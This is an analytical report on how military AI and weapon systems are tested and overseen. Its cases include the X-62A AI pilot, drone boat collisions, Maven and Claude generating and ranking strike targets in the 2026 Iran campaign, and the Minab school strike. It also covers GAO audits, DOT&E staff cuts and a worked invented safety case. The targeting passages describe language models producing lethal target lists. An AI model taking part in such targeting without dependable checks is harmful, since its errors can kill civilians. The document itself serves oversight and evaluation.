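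DefenseScoop (2024) reports that by September 2023 the X-62A had made 21 test flights and developers had changed more than 100,000 lines of its flight-critical software. That month it flew against an F-16 with a human pilot for the first time. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, then moved to offensive ones and finally to head-on passes. MeriTalk reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined closing speed, they would have covered the 2,000 feet in just over a second.

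An AI pilot beat a human 5–0 in a simulator, but according to The Washington Times (2024), nobody had yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. Its tactics may have depended on risks that no test team would accept in the air, so the result is weak evidence of how well an AI pilot would fly under those rules.

The flights do not provide that evidence either, because programme officials would not tell Defense News (2024) how often the X-62A won. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme at DARPA, said its purpose was to show that "we can safely test these AI agents". That result is useful, but it does not establish how skilled the AI pilot is in combat.

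The 21 flights are also a small sample. If one unchanging program had made all of them without a safety failure, the upper bound on its failure probability would be 13% per flight, at 95% confidence. But the team tried several AI pilots, changed an average of nearly 5,000 lines of software per flight, and sometimes loaded new software while the aircraft was in the air. Quick changes help engineers correct whatever the simulator got wrong, but each new version starts with no flight record. DARPA's *ACE* says that the combat manoeuvres continued in 2024.

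### Drone boats and other drones

In July 2025, two of the US Navy's drone boats collided during a trial off California. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage in which one boat is drifting and another hits it at high speed. Saronic had built one of the boats and BlackSea Technologies the other. A few weeks earlier, another BlackSea vessel had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers picked up the captain, who declined medical treatment.

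A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, according to a Reuters story carried by Dawn. The problems included failed communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomous software. If this account is right, testing the autonomous software alone might well have missed the communication failures. Testers would have needed to interrupt messages between the two systems, with the engine running and people nearby, and check that the boat stopped. They could have done most of that safely at a dock or in a hardware-in-the-loop test.

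Drones were flying in several wars by August 2026, but their autonomy still required "significant pilot involvement", according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026). Their combat record is therefore mainly evidence about people and software working together. A drone that has completed a thousand missions under a pilot's control may have spent very little time choosing its own targets. Steckler wants the Pentagon to modernise testing and invest in test sites, and warns that severely weakening testing could make soldiers less willing to use the systems.

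New evidence may take a while to appear. Kane and Chaudhry say that the Pentagon missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and has said nothing since about the projects' status.

### Language models and targeting in Iran

The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 to detect objects in images and video. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander ordered an attack, which killed two men and blew off a third man's arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and has not released the results of a second review. Maven detected the vehicle correctly, but a test of vehicle detection would not measure whether the people inside were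 fighters.

By the time the American campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026, Maven had become a system for planning strikes. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, it identified high-priority targets and helped choose weapons. Maven also included Anthropic's language model Claude. Kane and Chaudhry write that American commanders used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

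Published accounts differ on how much of this Claude did. Air Force Times says Claude ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes Maven as the main targeting technology, with language models supplying some of its information. The difference matters because summaries, rankings and coordinates would each need a different test for errors, and outsiders do not know which of these the model produced.

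A ranked list of targets is also harder to score than a label on an image, because experts may reasonably disagree about the order. Testers can still prepare files in which some records are out of date or contradict each other, and count how often the model flags these problems. They can ask the same question in different words and see whether the ranking changes. They can also give the files to teams of planners, with and without the model, and compare how many mistakes reach the final list.

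Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark in which language models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Those figures come from older models answering general questions, so they are weak evidence of how often Claude was wrong inside Maven, where it worked from military data. An error rate measured on one task cannot be assumed to hold for another. Kane and Chaudhry's more worrying point is that in May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of companies whose advanced models it allows on its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate them.

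Officials stress that people make the final decision, but how much protection this gives depends on what those people check. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed targets (2%) are wrong. If reviewers catch nine out of ten mistakes, two wrong targets remain. But if the mistakes come from an outdated database that the reviewers also use, all 20 remain. Reviewing each target for ten minutes would take about 167 hours, or seven people working around the clock for a day. That is possible, but worthwhile only if the reviewers have newer images or another independent source. Witnesses at a September 2026 hearing also warned that human approval may not be enough (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

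Supporters of Maven say it makes strikes more accurate. Shabibi, who worked with the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence for this. The article's title mentions a rise in civilian deaths, but that alone does not show that Maven caused the rise, because the fighting may have changed at the same time. To settle the question, the military would have to compare similar strikes planned with and without Maven, including the targets that planners rejected.

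### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that an American strike with two cruise missiles had killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon had not published its own investigation by 23 October 2026.

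No published official investigation has established what part AI played. Press reports about the Pentagon's inquiry largely agree that one cause was the military's use of old information. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times report that investigators had provisionally found the United States responsible and the targeting data outdated. The Decoder, summarising the Los Angeles Times, says that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the analyst's note and the relevant computer systems did not exchange data.

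Reports disagree about the role of Maven and Claude in the US strike on the Minab school in Iran. According to EconoTimes, people involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the site and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much. Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that planners did not necessarily use the Claude-powered tools for this strike. All of these accounts rely on unnamed sources, and outsiders cannot tell which is right until the Pentagon publishes its findings.

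The military has made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Maven can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. It still cannot correct the official databases. Testers could check the new functions by planting known errors in copies of old target files and counting how many of them Maven flags and how many correct records it flags by mistake.

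### Who oversees the Pentagon's AI

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published on 14 October 2026, examines how the Pentagon carries out its "Responsible AI" policy, which is supposed to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. The Pentagon's chief AI office leads this work, while the armed services and agencies apply the policy to their own systems. Officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department in February 2026 but thought the true number was probably higher.

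The council that coordinates the policy did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that the council could have helped with problems they ran into during that time. The council now meets again, but it has no charter that defines its duties or how often it must meet. The division responsible for the policy had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were unfinished.

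GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI system each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives these results:

- Seven said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know.
- Six had identified operational risks, and four had not.
- Four said that none of the system's requirements matched the principles of Responsible AI.
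- Nine had set up an oversight body in their guidance or begun to do so.

The Air Force said that companies did not reveal enough about the data and algorithms in their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The Marine Corps said that the Pentagon's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much targeting work takes place.

These answers date from the summer of 2025, before the Iran campaign, and GAO warns that they do not represent the whole department. Even if the ten systems had been a random sample, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from 7% to 65% of all systems. The unfilled posts and missed meetings are firmer evidence, because they concern the central office. GAO recommended giving the council a charter and addressing the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both, but officials had told GAO they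 were unlikely to fill the vacancies while they were reorganising the office.

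## Deciding to field a system and learning from its use

Officials nearly always have to decide whether to field a weapon before the evidence is complete. Keeping it out of service leaves people relying on an older defence or on none. According to DOT&E's *Missile Defense System*, in 2002 the Secretary of Defense let the Missile Defense Agency (MDA) adapt the usual acquisition steps so that it could deploy new defences as soon as the technology allowed. In 2010 a flight test exposed the vibration fault in a type of interceptor that the agency had already put into silos. Whether early deployment was a mistake depends on the alternative. In an attack, ten doubtful interceptors may be better than none, but having them may leave a country worse off if leaders trust them and take more risks.

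### Comparing two risks

Suppose a navy has new software that lets a ship fire automatically at incoming missiles (all figures here are invented). The ship's old system lets a missile through in 40% of attacks. The new software has passed 59 simulated attacks without a failure, which puts an upper limit of 5% on its failure rate at 95% confidence. The assessor also allows a 10% chance that a real attack contains something the simulation left out, so the new software fails in at most 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 14.5% of attacks. In 299 further tests with friendly aircraft, it never fired at one, which puts an upper limit of 1% per aircraft on the chance of a wrongful shot.

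The navy expects four attacks per deployment and is considering two modes for the software. In the first, it fires automatically only inside a zone closed to friendly aircraft, though about 20 stray into the zone per deployment. In the second, it also fires automatically in shared airspace, where 3,000 friendly flights come within range.

| Average per deployment | Closed zone | Shared airspace |
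|---|---|---|
| Attacks that get through the old system | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Attacks that get through the new software, at most | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Friendly aircraft the new software shoots down, at most | 0.2 | 30 |

In the closed zone, the new software prevents about one hit on the ship per deployment and puts at most 0.2 aircraft at risk. In shared airspace, the same software with the same test results could shoot down up to 30 aircraft. The true number may be zero, but an assessor who started with no opinion would expect about ten. Lowering that limit from 30 to 0.2 would take about 45,000 tests without a wrongful shot.

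Somebody also has to weigh the losses, because a hit on the ship might kill dozens of sailors, and a wrongful shot might kill one pilot or a planeload of passengers. Delay also adds to the losses, because the ship takes about one extra hit for each deployment it spends in the closed zone with the old system.

### Writing the safety case

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with one overall claim and divides that claim into smaller ones that evidence can support or refute. For the ship, the overall claim might be that automatic firing in the closed zone is safer than keeping the old system.

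| Smaller claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software stops most missiles | 59 simulated attacks and three live intercepts | The enemy may have decoys that nobody modelled | Review the case when a new type of missile appears |
| It rarely fires at friendly aircraft | 299 simulated approaches | Few tests combined a failed IFF with a lost data link | Automatic firing only in the closed zone |
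| It works as well after days of running | One run of 96 hours | A single run proves little | Restart every 48 hours |
| The crew can stop it | Drills with three crews | The crews knew the drills were coming | Surprise drills every week |

The people who write a safety case usually want the system in service, so a separate team should try to disprove its claim. Suppose this team simulates friendly helicopters that fly low and fast towards the ship with their IFF off, and the software fires at three of 40. If 1% of friendly flights look like that, the chance of a wrongful shot is 0.075% per friendly flight. The 299 random tests had about an 80% chance of missing the problem.

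This finding weakens the case for shared airspace much more than the case for the closed zone. In shared airspace, it means about two aircraft shot down per deployment. There was already too little evidence to support using the system in that mode, and now there is evidence against it. In the closed zone, the finding means about 0.015 aircraft shot down per deployment, well within the limit of 0.2.

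The case should also state how wrong its judgements would have to be to change the decision. The 10% allowance for surprises is a guess. If the chance of a surprise exceeded about 37%, the upper limit for the new software would be worse than the old system's 40%. The assessor can defend "below 37%" much more easily than "exactly 10%", especially since many surprises would defeat the old system too.

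The navy could reasonably approve automatic firing in the closed zone and refuse it in shared airspace.

### Conditions on use

Approval for a narrow use protects people only if the crew keeps to that use in a battle. The navy could attach several conditions:

- Place. The software should leave automatic mode by itself when the ship leaves the closed zone, because a busy crew may forget. It should do the same if it loses track of its own position.
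- Target. The software may fire only at objects that fly low, fast and towards the ship. Narrow criteria prevent some wrongful shots, such as Patriot's in 2003, but an enemy who learns them can send something slower.
- Running time. The limit should be a number, with an alarm when the crew reaches it. The Army's 1991 warning to Patriot crews gave no number.
- Running alongside the old system. On ships in shared airspace, the new software can receive live data and record what it would have done while the old system keeps control. Five ships with three deployments each would provide about 45,000 friendly flights, as many as the stronger claim needs. They would provide almost no evidence about missiles, and an update would restart the count.
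- Staged release. Suppose a fault has a 1% chance of appearing on any day at sea. One ship has a 26% chance of revealing it in 30 days, and five ships have a 95% chance in 60 days. If the whole fleet installs the software on the first day, every ship carries the fault before anyone has seen it.
- Withdrawal. The old version stays installed, crews practise switching back, and written orders say which events require it and who may decide. The delay in ordering a cease-fire on *Gettysburg* shows why such orders matter. Permanent repairs can take much longer, as the Navy's continuing corrections to Aegis show.

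### When human approval gives little protection

Requiring a person to approve each shot is the most familiar condition, but that person needs time to decide. Suppose the ship's radar first detects a low-flying missile 27 kilometres away. The software needs 10 seconds to track and identify it. The interceptor must hit it at least 5 kilometres from the ship and takes 6 seconds to get there. If the missile flies at 300 metres per second, the crew has about 57 seconds to decide, which is enough to check another display and try a radio call. At 900 metres per second, the crew has about 8 seconds, which is enough for little more than pressing the approval button.

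Operators who approve a system's recommendations also need information that didn't come from the software. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had little such information. Kane and Chaudhry warn that language models' fluent recommendations and precise coordinates may make operators defer to them too readily.

A navy can measure how well crews catch a system's mistakes by planting wrong recommendations in drills. If crews reject 12 out of 20, they catch about 60% of such mistakes, with a 95% interval from 36% to 81%. At the 60% rate, the upper limit in shared airspace would fall from 30 aircraft to about 12, which is still far too many.

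People can contribute more to slower decisions, such as whether to close the zone, which rules to load and when to allow automatic firing. They may have hours to make these decisions, and can ask other ships and air traffic controllers for information.

### Independent review and the cuts at DOT&E

The invented safety case depended on a separate team with the skills and access to find the helicopter problem. At the Pentagon, DOT&E is responsible for much of that work. In May 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth cut the office's authorised civilian posts to 30. At the time, 106 people held its 126 posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). In his order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth blamed "redundant, non-essential,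 non-statutory functions" for slowing the delivery of weapons. He expected to save $300 million a year.

*Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said the office's plans to oversee Golden Dome's testing were also part of the reason for the cuts. The public record does not settle whether the sources were right.

GAO's audit of June 2026 describes practical effects beyond the lost posts. A halt to a support contract disrupted DOT&E's access to test data for about two months, and the loss of secure offices made classified work harder. According to Military Times, the office also lost its senior deputy directors, who had ranked roughly level with two-star generals in dealings with the armed services. By February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on a faster acquisition route called the middle tier. Its staff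 feared that the services could use that route to avoid operational testing.

Those staff have an interest in a larger office, and GAO confirmed no case of harm. The lack of confirmed cases is weak reassurance, though, because an office with fewer experts will find fewer hidden faults. Congress had asked the Pentagon to give its own account of the effects within 60 days of a spending law's passage, but the Pentagon had not done so by May 2026.

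In June, GAO suggested, without making formal recommendations, that Congress consider requiring oversight of the faster programmes. It also suggested that Congress consider whether DOT&E has enough authority over its own staffing and whether the Pentagon needs its own store of test data.

### The case for faster testing

*After DOT&E* (Jones, 2025) argues that testing should begin early and continue throughout a weapon's life. The government would own the data, and DOT&E would assess it continuously instead of approving each plan. Programme managers describe DOT&E's reviews as a "black box", with long waits and demands for new tests late in development.

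That would have helped in several of the cases above, because faults found in late testing are expensive to correct. It is a weaker argument for having fewer testers. Jones cites a 2015 GAO study which found that DOT&E had disputes with fewer than 10% of the programmes reviewed from 2010 to 2014, and that these disputes usually had modest effects on cost and schedule. GAO thought DOT&E's concerns were valid in the few serious disputes. The expected saving is only about 0.2% of the Pentagon's budget for research, development and testing, which Jones puts at over $150 billion.

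An earlier GAO audit, from December 2025, also supports faster development, but by involving testers more. The Pentagon expected 79 major weapon programmes to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, compared with 10 years for a similar group in 2019. Programme staff often blame testing for delays, but GAO's auditors said that tests often reveal unrealistic assumptions managers made years before.

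They made 13 recommendations to the Pentagon and the armed services, mainly for changes to their written policies:

- Testers should help plan a programme from the start.
- Testing should happen in repeated short cycles, with design changes between them.
- Testers should have access to digital twins, which are detailed computer models of a particular system, and to the linked design data behind them.
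- Users should give their opinions throughout development.

The Pentagon agreed with seven of the recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. In August 2026 Senator Warren's office said the Pentagon had not yet addressed any of them.

Hegseth announced a wider overhaul in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Fielding a prototype early can reduce operational risk if soldiers find its faults in exercises and engineers correct them before a war. If nobody looks for the faults, early fielding only shifts risk from the programme's managers to the soldiers.

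### New AI models within 30 days

The Pentagon's AI strategy goes further. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, told its chief AI office to arrange for the latest models to be available "within 30 days of public release". Whether a model can be made available that quickly is to be a main criterion in buying it. The memorandum lists testing among the possible "blockers" to progress and creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly. The board can waive rules that are not set by law, which include much of the guidance on testing AI but not the requirement for operational testing of major weapons before mass production.

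The strategy's main argument is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An old model has faults too, and commanders who wait may face an enemy with a better model. The memorandum also calls for giving operators AI and collecting their comments within days, which would reveal some problems sooner than a long approval process. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth says the department now treats barriers in testing and other areas as "operational risks".

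Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers needed to be removed, but object that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate models at this speed. They expect that operators who do not know how a model fails will stop trusting it and work around it, which would defeat the purpose of adopting it quickly. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 repeated the one-month deadline and also called for reliable and controllable AI, but it did not name an office to ensure this or direct funding for it.

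Thirty days is enough time to test a new model for some uses. Automated tests can put many thousands of questions to it in that time, which may be enough for software that drafts routine letters. Trials with military planners are slower. If teams complete 30 trials a day for 20 working days without a serious error, the 600 trials put an upper limit of about 0.5% on the error rate. A system that proposes 1,000 targets in a day could still make up to five serious errors a day at that rate. The next model would need new trials.

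The strategy's weakness is that it sets one deadline for uses with very different consequences. Under it, officials must measure deployment speed, usage, effect on missions and "model objectivity", but the unclassified text sets no specific measure of errors in military tasks. An official whose superiors track only the first few of these measures has little reason to delay a model for more testing.

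Congress has considered adding some safeguards. In May 2026, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* proposed a framework for rapid deployment, a programme for reporting AI incidents and rules for quickly rechecking AI-enabled systems. A later text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes sections on DOT&E's deputy directors, public access to its annual reports and an alternative route for testing. The bill was not yet law.

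### What recent wars add

Real use can correct a decision that testing got wrong, if somebody collects and studies the data. In fiscal year 2025, the MDA extensively analysed how its systems had performed in combat. According to DOT&E, this helped the agency assess the systems, improve software and tactics, and identify features to add to the test programme. The additions to the test programme may matter longest, because engineers can then test every later version against what happened in combat.

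During that year, Aegis destroyers and THAAD helped defend Israel against Iranian ballistic missiles, and THAAD also faced missiles from the Houthis. In the 12-day war of June 2025, Iran fired a salvo at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar, where DOT&E says Patriot "showed some capability" against a raid. In these events, many real missiles arrived together and crews ran their equipment for days in a war, conditions that tests often lack. DOT&E gives no success rates in its public account, though, and says that tests and simulations of THAAD still need to cover more complex raids.

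The account stops in September 2025, five months before the American campaign against Iran began. DOT&E's next annual report would normally be the first to cover how regional defences performed in the 2026 war.

The war in Ukraine shows why learning has to be quick. Both sides keep changing their drones, missiles and jamming, so software updated only once a year may be out of date. But frequent updates leave little evidence about each version. Suppose a drone defence system is used in 100 engagements a week. A version used for two weeks without a failure has a record of 200 engagements, which limits its failure probability to about 1.5%. A version used for a year without a failure would have a record of 5,200 and a limit of about 0.06%, but much of that record would come from engagements with an enemy that has since changed how it fights.

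Recorded data can reduce this conflict. Engineers can replay thousands of past engagements through a new version overnight and examine every case where the decision changes. Replay can't fully test a system that steers its own sensors, because the recording contains no echoes from places where only the new version would have pointed the radar. Engineers can also keep a small safety check unchanged while they update the software around it, so that the check builds up a longer record.

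None of this helps an independent assessor who cannot see the data, and DOT&E still lacks the Army's records on Patriot in Ukraine.

### How interception counts mislead

Governments often summarise a missile attack by the percentage intercepted, but one battle can produce many percentages. Suppose an enemy launches 100 missiles. Ten break up in flight, and 30 head for empty land, so crews let them fall. The crews fire 120 interceptors at the other 60. Observers see explosions close to 48 of these missiles, but six of their warheads survive and land in the defended area. The defence has destroyed 42 warheads, and 18 have got through.

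| What the percentage measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles that did not reach the defended area | 82 of 100 | 82% |
| Apparent interceptions among missiles engaged | 48 of 60 | 80% |
| Warheads destroyed among missiles engaged | 42 of 60 | 70% |
| Warheads destroyed among all missiles launched | 42 of 100 | 42% |
| Warheads destroyed per interceptor fired | 42 of 120 | 35% |

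A spokesperson could truthfully give the first figure, but listeners might think that the interceptors had stopped 82% of the missiles. The 42% figure is misleading in the other direction, because it counts as failures the missiles that crews sensibly ignored. The third row is the best guide to whether an engagement works, and the last row shows how fast the defence will run out of interceptors.

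The third row is also hard to fill in, because an explosion in the sky does not show what happened to the warhead. Officials disagreed about this even after the carefully measured homeland defence test of September 2006. In a war, investigators may have to match radar records with craters and fragments, and both sides have reasons to exaggerate.

A correct average success rate can be a poor predictor of how a defence will perform in the next attack, as in the earlier jamming example. If a defence stops 95% of 90 old missiles and 40% of ten new ones, it stops 89.5% overall, but it will stop a much smaller share once the enemy sends mostly new ones.

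A more useful public record would show how many missiles of each type threatened defended places, how many of these the crews engaged, how many warheads they destroyed and how many interceptors they used. It would also list every shot at a friendly aircraft, which an interception rate leaves out, along with the software version in use that day.
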